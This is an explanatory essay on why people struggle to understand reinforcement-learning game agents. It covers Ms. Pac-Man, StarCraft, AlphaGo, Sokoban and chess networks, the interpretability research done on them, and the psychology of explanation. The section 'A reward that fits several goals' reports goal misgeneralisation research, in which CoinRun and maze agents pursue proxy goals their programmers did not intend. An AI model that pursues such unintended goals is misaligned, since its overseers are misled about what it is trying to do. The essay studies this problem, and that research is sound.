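# Why people struggle to understand self-learning game agents, and what explanations do for them

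## What a self-learning game agent is, and who needs it explained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in a game or some other setting and receives a number, its reward, after each action. Over many attempts, its behaviour shifts towards whatever brings in more reward. Such agents, including AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, have beaten professional players. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) discusses driving and the dispatch of electric power as practical uses. Research on explainable reinforcement learning tries to make the agents' choices understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers in this field.

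The arcade game Ms. Pac-Man gives a good example of a choice that needs explaining. The player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, recorded a trained agent playing and cut the recordings into short clips that each stop just before a decisive move. In one clip, the character is heading down and can turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards more dots. Half of the 40 participants saw only the clip and some screenshots. Of these, 75% predicted a left turn, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. The agent went down instead, which raises the question of why it passed up the cherry.

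The spectators had reasoned sensibly. A dot in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 10 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020). In the similar Pacman game used in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), a cherry is worth 100, according to the instructions for players. Iyer and colleagues comment that the agent "has no knowledge of game rules" and has simply learned to maximise its reward. That would be true whichever way the agent turned, so it doesn't explain why the agent didn't turn left.

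### How the agent learns

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, which here is roughly what is on the screen. An action is a move the agent can make, such as pushing the joystick left. The reward after an action is the change in the score. A policy is the learned rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a whole game.

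Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for doing this from the screen image alone. Their program, the deep Q-network, played seven Atari games with one design and surpassed a human expert on three. Game-playing programs have since become far more capable, but research on explanation still uses the method. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained their Ms. Pac-Man agents with it, adding a newer component for processing the image.

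The network takes in the last four screen frames, shrunk to grey pictures of 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a Q-value for each available action. The Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. At the start, the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) are random, so the estimates are worthless. The agent's first moves are also random, which takes it into situations it would otherwise never meet. Over the first million frames, the share of random moves falls from 100% to 10%. The rest of the time, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

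After every move, the program stores a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws 32 stored records at random and compares the network's Q-value for each with a target. The target is the recorded reward plus the highest Q-value the network currently gives for the next state, with that value scaled down a little because it lies in the future. The program then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between the two. Mnih and colleagues ran this loop for 10 million frames.

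No one tells the network which move was right at any point in the loop. The target includes one of the network's estimates, so it changes as the network does. When people train a program on labelled examples, by contrast, they fix the right answers before learning begins.

The reward used in training can differ from the score on the screen. Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so that games with very different scoring could share one set of training settings. Under that rule a cherry earns the agent no more than a dot, so a spectator who reasons from the scoreboard uses the wrong values. The rule cannot explain the puzzling move, though, because Iyer and colleagues replaced it with a scaling that kept the differences in reward between objects.

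In games for two or more players, the program needs an opponent, and developers often have it play against itself, a method known as self-play. The backgammon program TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level this way about twenty years before the Atari work.

### What a Q-value leaves out

The Q-value has an exact definition. Write γ (gamma) for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, and rₖ for the reward k steps ahead, with r₀ the reward for the present action. Then

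Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

where s is the present state, a is the action, and E stands for the expected value, that is, the average over all the ways the game might go if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Each reward in the sum shrinks by a factor of γ for every step of delay.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has two possible actions and always takes the one with the higher Q-value. The first action brings 10 points three steps later and nothing else, so its Q-value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The second brings 5 points at once, so its Q-value is 5, and the agent takes the first. With γ = 0.7, the first action's Q-value is only 3.43, so the agent takes the second. An agent's move can therefore depend partly on a setting that a programmer picked before training started.

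A spectator who could read both numbers off the screen would learn which action the agent rates higher and by how much, but not what rewards it expects or when. Adding up the separate rewards gives the Q-value, but they can't be recovered from the sum, because many different futures add up to 7.29. For example, 9 points two steps ahead gives the same figure as an even chance of 20 points three steps ahead. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The two numbers are close and the totals before discounting are equal, but the upward route gives its whole reward at the end, while the downward route gives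 some at almost every step.

The same goes for the cherry. "Down" had the higher Q-value, possibly because the dots would come sooner, because the agent tended to meet a ghost in the left-hand corridor during training, or because the network's estimate for the cherry was bad.

Much of the early work on explaining AI dealt with image classifiers, which are simpler to explain than game agents. The label a classifier gives one photograph has no effect on the next, so someone explaining it only has to find the parts of the picture that mattered. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Automated Rationale Generation* that earlier decisions in a game influence later ones, so an explanation has to connect the present action with its effect on future actions. If Ms. Pac-Man turns left, the screens that follow will be different and she will meet the ghosts in different places. Whether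 the turn was good or bad depends mostly on what happens in those later screens.

A person can often check a classifier's label against the picture, but there is usually no known correct answer for a move in the middle of a game. Towers and colleagues (2025) add that training optimizes the total reward over an episode (one game from start to finish) and the next action only indirectly. A move that looks poor by itself may therefore be part of a sequence that increases the total reward.

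### Who asks, and what they want to know

People without AI training meet these agents in several roles, and their questions differ by role. A spectator asks about the move that just happened. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites the transparency standard IEEE P7001, in which end users are expected to want plain-language answers to two questions, "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if ...?". The second question is more useful to a player who has to anticipate the agent as an opponent. A player may also hope to learn from the agent. Iyer and colleagues suggest that people could examine its odd choices for benefits that human players have missed.

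A teammate has to fit their own actions to the agent's. For people who work with an agent, Iyer and colleagues adopt a definition of transparency that covers the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning, which is much more than the reason for one move. Ehsan and colleagues note that when the agent fails or does something unexpected, the human partner must also decide how to respond, and the right response depends on what led to the behaviour.

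Game designers are also users, and Zhu, Liapis and colleagues show in *Explainable AI for Designers* that designers on the same project can need different things. Someone building levels may only need a list of what a computer-controlled character can do in a given situation and how likely each action is; a full account of how the character works could be more than they can use. Someone balancing the game may need to know exactly why the character did something unexpected, since the game's own numbers may be at fault.

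The stakes are higher for operators of control systems. Qing and colleagues give a mild case, in which a navigation agent recommends a strange route to avoid a traffic jam but doesn't explain why, so the driver cannot tell good advice from a malfunction. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) starts from worse cases, such as robotaxis that brake needlessly hard near cyclists and so risk being hit from behind. An operator in that position wants to find the cause. The user study in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether people without AI expertise could do this by identifying which features of an agent's surroundings had led to an unexpected or undesirable action.

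Developers, by contrast, look for detail they can use to change the training, while a short account in words may serve end users better, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An explanation that helps one group can be useless to another, and it is hard to know whom it helps without testing it on people. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that research in the field routinely skips such tests.

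### One decision or the whole agent

All these users are building a mental model, their own account of how the agent works, which they use to predict what it will do. The viewers who expected a left turn had a model something like "it goes for the most valuable thing nearby". Zhu and colleagues treat understanding as how closely a person's mental model matches how the agent actually works. The usual check is to ask people what the agent will do in a particular case.

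Explanations can inform a mental model at two levels. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the move away from the cherry. A global explanation describes the whole policy, such as clearing nearby dots before going after fruit. Saulières uses the same distinction when reviewing earlier surveys. A good local explanation does not guarantee a good prediction, because the reason for a move in one corridor may not apply in the next.

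Rachum and colleagues argue that some questions fall between the two levels. They imagine a music service that works well except that it answers 10% of all requests with *The Final Countdown*. Any single playing of the song is unobjectionable, so a local explanation would not reveal the fault. A description of the entire policy would obscure it among everything the service does properly. The operator needs an explanation of one recurring pattern, which the researchers propose to measure with a number computed from the policy that is higher when the pattern is stronger. They have not yet built a method that explains such a number, but the example shows why "explain the agent" is too vague a request.

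In a count pooled from three surveys, 105 papers explained single actions, 192 explained whole policies, and only 3 explained the agent's objective, meaning what it is trying to achieve. That is a surprisingly small number, because the same move can be good or bad depending on the objective. The 2025 study by Towers and colleagues used four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. Moving towards a ghost is a blunder for the agent rewarded for staying alive, but good play for the agent rewarded for losing a life. A spectator who doesn't know which agent is playing may understand the move and still draw the wrong conclusion about the agent.

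### Convincing explanations and true ones

If the agent had turned left, nearly everyone in the room would have accepted the explanation "it went for the cherry", whether or not the cherry had any effect on the Q-values. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software whose terms also apply to game agents, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

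Researchers disagree about how faithfully an explanation for lay users must reflect the agent's actual decision process. Ehsan and colleagues chose to give up some faithfulness for explanations that arrive in real time and that anyone can follow. Their system produces rationales, which are justifications worded as a human player might word them, and they acknowledge that these need not reveal how the agent really decided. Zhu and colleagues take the opposite view, at least in principle: "Explanation without introspection is not explanation." Even so, they allow that watching what an agent does in many situations may be enough to form a correct mental model, and they prefer this approach for some designers. The dispute matters a great deal for an operator deciding whether to override the agent, but less for someone watching a game for fun, who loses little if the commentary is partly invented.

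It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful because nobody can observe the decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes for language models. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Game agents built on neural networks pose the same difficulty, and Zhu and colleagues remark that the programmers face it too.

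## Why programmers cannot read an agent's reasons from its network

A game agent's programmers write its reward, network layout and training procedure. Training then produces the policy as a set of unlabeled weights. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of AlphaGo's creators as saying that the team made only the data sets and training algorithms, and that "we have no idea what moves it will come up with".

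Programs with handwritten rules are easier to understand. The chess program Stockfish 8 uses formulas that its developers wrote to measure properties such as king safety. A developer who wonders why it prefers a move can calculate how that move would change each formula's result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) use these formulas to study Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose neural network learned by playing against itself. They need Stockfish's formulas because nobody knows how Leela's network represents king safety, or whether it does so in a form that a chess player would recognise.

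Examining a network neuron by neuron doesn't reveal the agent's reasons. Each neuron has a number, its activation, for a given position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed three chess players where on the board various parts of a newer Leela network became active, and asked them to score the consistency of each pattern from 1 to 5. Single neurons averaged 2.05. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so a neuron contributes to many unrelated features and a feature involves many neurons.

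Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent becomes hard to understand in the step from training to finished model. Anyone can inspect the training program, which works through its steps in order, but it condenses an enormous amount of experience into a policy that reacts at once. They conclude that the explanation of such a policy lies in the process that created it. That is true, but it is hard to explain a particular decision this way. A full log of an Atari agent's training would hold millions of small adjustments to the weights, and the reason for passing up one cherry would be spread across many of them.

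### One number for many futures

An agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each action, also reveal little about its reasons, because many different futures can give the same Q-value. Newer agents often don't compute Q-values. Their networks have one output for the policy and another, the critic, that estimates future reward for the current state as a whole rather than for each action. This estimate combines even more possible futures than a Q-value, because it averages over the available actions as well as what could follow each one.

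In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid with walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that loses 0.1 points of reward with every step. Inside its network they found a kind of map that marks the squares on the agent's and the boxes' future routes, and they think the critic probably just counts the marked squares. That would be sensible, since the agent loses more reward on a longer route. But two levels with completely different solutions of the same length would then get nearly the same value. A programmer who read that value would learn roughly how much work was left, but not which box would go where. The random moves an agent makes during training can also distort such estimates.

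### A reward that fits several goals

Programmers know the reward exactly because they wrote it, but they can be wrong to treat it as the agent's goal, even when the reward is faultless and the agent plays well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this using CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

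After training, the agent got through these levels competently. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, and it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same behaviour and the same 10 points, so the reward favoured neither. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its programmers intended.

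Success rates can wrongly suggest that an agent is looking for the coin, because an agent on its way to the right often runs into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with similar training got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

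"Go right" was only a guess about what the agent had learned, since "go to the wall" fits the training levels just as well. To find out which was right, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the critic's value was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall. Across 950 images, whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to the critic's values. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal in one training run. A programmer who relied on the critic's values would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

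The team produced similar confusions in other games. One agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportion, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, for instance because it comes up more often. The second agent needed a key for every chest, so it got plenty of practice at finding keys.

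More varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it wherever it was. But programmers have to know which feature to vary, and they could hardly learn that by watching the agent in its training levels, where it behaves perfectly.

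### Moves from outside human practice

When an agent plays much as people do, its programmers can often supply a reason for a move from their own knowledge of the game, but self-play can take an agent beyond that knowledge. AlphaGo trained first on human games and then against versions of itself. In the second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move went "against all conventional teaching", according to a comment on the match at Google Arts & Culture. AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move, according to the same comment.

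After the game, DeepMind's developers could look up such figures and AlphaGo's estimate of the chance of winning, which it makes by searching through possible continuations. These showed that the move was very unusual for a person and that the program rated it highly. But the developers couldn't read off the kind of reason a Go teacher gives, such as which stones the move supports or which area it claims. The one-in-ten-thousand figure measures only how surprising the move was, and the estimated chance of winning merges many continuations into one number. The developers couldn't rely on their own judgement of the game either. The creator quoted on Wikipedia said that the program's moves were much better than the team could have come up with.

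The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of the move during self-play. Training involves much chance, so a second AlphaGo with the same code and human games might never have tried such moves or discovered how good they were. If so, AlphaGo played the move partly because of an accident of training. Researchers have since extracted concepts from its successor, AlphaZero, but the people watching AlphaGo's match had no such help.

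### Plans that nobody programmed

AlphaGo's developers at least wrote its search procedure, but many agents have no such procedure. They are model-free, which means that the programmers give them no model of the game for simulating moves in advance. The network takes in the board and outputs a move. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups looked inside Sokoban and chess networks and found evidence of planning, although one might expect such agents to run on habits alone.

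The Sokoban agents use a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next and, in this design, runs its calculations three times before each move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one such agent with probes. A probe is a very simple program that learns to predict a fact from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations probably contain that fact in some form. Each probe received the activations for one square of the board and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Probes with only 160 parameters did far better than probes given the board itself instead of the activations.

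When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious but impossible route, then switched to a longer one. To check that the agent used these plans, the team altered the activations that encode them, and could steer the agent into carrying out a different plan. But the revised version of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes most of the levels Bush and colleagues used for their probes as too simple to need long-term planning, and tests its own probes on harder levels.

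Taufeeque and colleagues then found a way to read the plan without probes. Their network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation for every square of the board. They inspected the channels by hand and found that 59 hold the plan. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square (or, in some channels, the agent) will move right from there. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

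The researchers also tried to make the agent take a different action of their choice. In a set of 10,000 moves, altering the plan channels for both the boxes and the agent worked 88.1% of the time. Altering only the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

The weights that connect the channels show how the network forms its plan. The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets, then extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along the route and erases it, so that another route can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

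The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the network finishes building it sooner, and the researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer one. The values in the plan channels don't reflect a route's length at all. A programmer might easily have assumed that the agent compares the routes' penalties, since it loses 0.1 points for every step. The penalty presumably explains why training favoured this mechanism, but it plays no direct part in the choice between two routes.

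Leela's network is a harder case, with 109 million parameters. In normal play it guides a search program, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that it solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each puzzle has one winning line: the player's move, the opponent's reply, the player's next move and sometimes more. They wanted to know whether the network represents that third move while it is choosing the first.

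To find out, they ran the network on a puzzle and replaced its activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position, such as one with an extra piece. When they did this at the square where the third move would land, the probability of the correct first move fell, on average by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. No other square mattered nearly as much, except the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

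One small part of the network seemed to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The researchers set a single number in this part to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Other parts follow the way particular pieces move, and the network seems to use them to work out what a piece could do after the third move. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

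The tests are good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions, but they show much less about how it does so. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the exact algorithms well. They also picked puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely. Cruz (2025) later found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly between positions.

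### What access to the weights allows

One could object that these agents aren't opaque, since anyone who has the weights has everything that determines the network's output. They can run the same position as often as they like, change any number and see what happens, which nobody can do with a human player. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that people can understand the behaviour of their trained agent. They used this understanding to get the agent to solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. To do this, they multiplied the weights responsible for extending routes by 1.4.

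The objection is right that access makes understanding possible, but it takes a lot of work. Several research projects studied the same network design, and Taufeeque and colleagues still describe their result as partial. They found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. As far as they know, theirs is still the most detailed description of a network this complex, and the network plays a single puzzle game on a small board.

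Researchers had to train additional models to get readable parts from Leela. Lin and colleagues built replacements for the network's layers that imitate the layers' output but use only a few active features at a time. They trained these replacements on data from 800 million board squares. The chess players rated the two kinds of new feature 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 2.05 for single neurons. Some labels still fit poorly. A feature for the opponent's knights matched its label every time, but one for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen matched its label in 67% of the cases where it was active, and it was active in only 10% of the cases that the label describes.

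With these features, the team examined a position in which White can give checkmate immediately with a queen capture. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The researchers switched features off, followed the effects through the network, and found that it had placed too much weight on defence around one of the pawns. This is roughly the kind of explanation a spectator would want, but getting it for one position took a specialised research method.

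Even a correct account of part of the network can lead to a wrong prediction. Sandmann and colleagues fed the activations from each layer of Leela's network straight into its output stage to see which move it would choose at that point. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first in an earlier layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate, and repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on them. The look-ahead was working normally, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles the network chose a quiet move over the winning one.

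To test whether this preference for safety was responsible, the researchers shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network put less emphasis on countering the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Access to the weights let the researchers find a fault and correct much of it, although they can't say exactly how the network implements its preference for safety.

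The forgotten puzzles are less encouraging for a programmer who hopes to predict a network's move from its internals. In 97.0% of them, the network's value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the one after the move it chose. An expert who had found the look-ahead and checked it against the value output would still have predicted the winning move, which the network did not choose.

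## How people misread an agent's play

Most people who watch a game agent see only its play, and could do little with its weights if they saw them. They pick out the events that seem to matter, decide what the agent was after, and fill the gaps with what a person in its place would have wanted. People do this even with simple shapes. In 1944, the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. Asked to describe it, viewers talked about the shapes' intentions, emotions and personalities.

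Miller (2017) recounts this experiment in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how people explain things to one another. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought most explainable AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

### Reasons and causes

Miller takes much of his account of behaviour from the psychologist Malle. According to Malle, people first judge whether an action was intentional. If they think it wasn't, they give only a cause, such as a habit or a physical mishap. If they think it was, they usually give a reason, meaning what the person wanted and believed, such as "She turned left because she wanted the cherry and thought the corridor was safe". Miller also cites experiments in which people preferred to mention desires and left out beliefs that were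 already clear, so the explanation becomes "she wanted the cherry".

"Why" can also mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Miller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which planets are round because of physics, without anyone intending it, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them that way.

A trained agent doesn't fit either case well. Its programmers wanted it to score points, so the policy as a whole has a purpose, much as a ball bearing does. But nobody chose the turn in the corridor, and the agent may have made it only because training happened to leave that action with a slightly higher Q-value. A spectator who asks what the turn was for will probably think of a purpose even if it had none.

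### The move people expected

Miller's main finding is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another they expected. They rarely want to know everything that led to the event. He calls the event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may wonder why she didn't leave it closed, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. "Because she was hot" answers only the first question, since being hot is an equally good reason to turn on the air conditioning.

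For the spectators of Ms. Pac-Man who expected a left turn, that turn was the obvious foil. If they asked why the character went down instead, "there was food that way" would not help, since there was food to the left too. They would need to know how the two routes differed. *Explainable AI* (2017), a short companion to Miller's review, presents this as an advantage for programmers, because finding the difference between two cases is often easier than finding every cause of one.

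People often leave unsaid the foil, the alternative they have in mind when they ask why the agent did something. In conversation, a listener can usually guess it from the wording and tone, but a spectator's foil comes from their own idea of good play, to which the program has no direct access. Miller points out that when people do state the foil, they also reveal which part of the agent's behaviour they don't understand.

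Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think people also ask about plain facts out of curiosity. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a more basic doubt from Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts without a special theory. Neither objection matters much for puzzling moves in a game because, according to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them.

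Miller's second finding is that people select one or two causes from a very large number, and that biases affect which ones they choose. The agent's move depended on the positions of the ghosts, the remaining dots, the discount factor and millions of training steps, but the spectators attributed it to the cherry.

Miller also found that people are less satisfied with an explanation that gives a probability than with one that gives a cause. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers imagine a rescue robot that justifies a left turn by reporting an 11% higher probability of clearing the first floor within ten minutes. They expect its supervisor to ask why, what could happen next and which other outcomes the robot considered. Even if the robot's numbers are accurate, the supervisor may still have to make up an explanation that connects them.

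### What StarCraft spectators notice

Spectators have to notice an event before they can ask why it happened. In the strategy game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases, send out scouts and fight, all at once, and professionals often perform several hundred actions a minute. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017), 20 students watched a 16-minute recorded match in pairs. All had played StarCraft for at least ten hours, and none studied computer science. The researchers told them that one player was an unfinished AI with some flaws, but both players were human professionals.

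The students generally believed the story. One said that the supposed AI "must have been programmed to spam". Another noticed that it sometimes behaved like a human, which should have counted against the story, but considered that the AI might be trying to act like one.

The researchers classified 202 questions that the students asked aloud. Most of them, 148, were about what was happening or had happened, such as whether a player had just killed a scout. Only 21 were about why a player had or hadn't done something, and about half of those followed a surprise. Two pairs who thought the play was standard asked no why-questions. That fits Miller's account, but two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the questions. The researchers also warn that students may have kept quiet when they didn't expect their partner to know the answer.

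The students also wrote down the events they considered critical to the outcome, 228 in all. Eight of the ten pairs listed the building of new bases, which bring in more resources. The match had eight such events, and only one pair caught them all. The researchers traced nine of the misses to distractions, eight of which were a fight or the prospect of one. Some pairs even missed a new base a minute and a half into the match, when the game had only 13 objects.

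Attention to scouting fell more sharply. Students noted it in the first half of the match but hardly at all once the fighting started, although the players kept scouting and at least one student called good scouting critical. A spectator who watches only the battles may credit the winner with clever fighting when the winner had more resources or better information.

Professional commentators have the same problem. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) analysed ten StarCraft II games, again between human players, with commentary by 16 professionals. During one game, two commentators had the camera on a fight and missed a second fight in which a player lost a base. They then had to work out what had happened.

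Of the commentators' 1,024 explanations, 595 described what was happening and 376 described what could happen. Only 27 explained why a player had done something, and 6 explained why a player hadn't. An explanation could count in more than one category. Dodge and colleagues suggest that the "why" explanations may have been rare because an expert audience was seldom surprised, or because there was no time to connect past events with present ones. Their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

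The commentators often gave a general rule instead of a reason. For example, when one player had units on the far side of the map, a commentator said that the opponent obviously needed more fighters, which meant fewer workers. This implies a reason the opponent wasn't building workers, and that reason is probably right for a professional who knows the same rule. But a learned agent might make the same choice for another reason, and then the rule would be a poor guide to its next choice.

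People can overlook most of an agent's faults even when they are searching for them. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) reports a study in which people looked for ten bugs in an agent and found 8% of them on average. Others, who followed a structured review that took them repeatedly through what happened, why and how, found 23%. This second group also filed about twice as many reports, and most reports in each group did not identify any of the ten bugs.

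### How people describe the agent's next step

The Oregon State studies of 2017 show what people look for in a match, but they can't show how people explain a real learned agent. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to showing this. In this 2020 study, 30 people recruited online watched trained agents play StarCraft II. A third saw only the play, a third also read explanations based on the agent's state and action, and a third read explanations based on cause and effect. Everyone then watched new play, predicted the agent's next action and explained its behaviour in their own words. Each person did this eight times, which gave 240 written explanations.

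Many of these explanations use the language of desires and beliefs. One participant thought the artificial player "will want to train marines right away" so that it could attack soon. Another wrote that the point of the game was to destroy the enemy's base, and that the AI "incorrectly" thought the next step was to attack. This participant attributed to the program both a goal and a mistaken belief about how to reach it.

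The researchers sorted the explanations by theme. Participants mostly mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, such as the number of buildings. References to future actions came third. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could train soldiers to attack. The researchers recognised this as an opportunity chain, a pattern known from psychology in which one event enables a second, which causes a third. For example, installing a light switch enables someone to flip it, which turns on the light. The researchers then built an explanation method based on these chains.

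The study probably overstates how naturally people explain an action by what it enables later. Participants had just predicted the agent's next action, so they were already thinking ahead. The third-ranked theme also covers future actions in general, so explanations in which one action enables another may be rarer than its rank suggests. Still, "barracks, then soldiers, then attack" is a sensible guess about StarCraft, because players need barracks to train soldiers. Participants could have reasoned this way about any competent player without knowing anything about the agent.

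### The robots of Arc Raiders

To players of Embark Studios' game Arc Raiders, the robot enemies seemed to get smarter. The robots searched common hiding places and found better angles to shoot from, and some squeezed into ever tighter spaces. According to PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning*, people theorized that the robots were learning players' habits and how to counter them.

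The theory seems to have grown out of the studio's real use of machine learning. In 2021, one of its engineers gave a talk about using machine learning to teach the robots to move around, so that the animators didn't have to create every movement by hand. But the game's design director, Virgil Watkins, told PC Gamer that the robots had learned only to walk and navigate this way. The studio's designers and engineers wrote the robots' behaviours and attacks.

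The players' mistake is understandable. A robot that checks a popular hiding place looks the same whether it learned about the place from players or follows a rule written by a designer who expected people to hide there. Players were right to see a purpose in the search, but it was the designer's. If the robots learned, a hiding place would become more dangerous each time someone used it, whereas with fixed rules it would stay as safe as before unless the studio changed the game. A player could test this by using one odd hiding place many times and counting how often the robots found it. A few encounters can't show which explanation is right, especially if players remember the clever searches and forget the robots that walked past.

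The robots also show why it is risky to treat an agent as a single mind. Their walking is learned and their tactics are not, yet players who heard about the learned walking drew conclusions about the tactics. Miller cites experiments in which people expected more consistency from an individual than from a group. A game character looks like an individual, but its parts can have different origins or even conflict, as the CoinRun agent's policy and critic did.

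### When a purpose helps prediction

People can still usefully think of agents as having goals. Miller notes that beliefs and desires may not be the true causes of human behaviour either, yet people use them to predict one another. Similarly, someone who assumes that the Sokoban agent wants its boxes on the targets and prefers short routes will probably predict many of its moves. They would be wrong about how the network chooses between routes, but this would matter only in unusual cases, such as when researchers alter the network.

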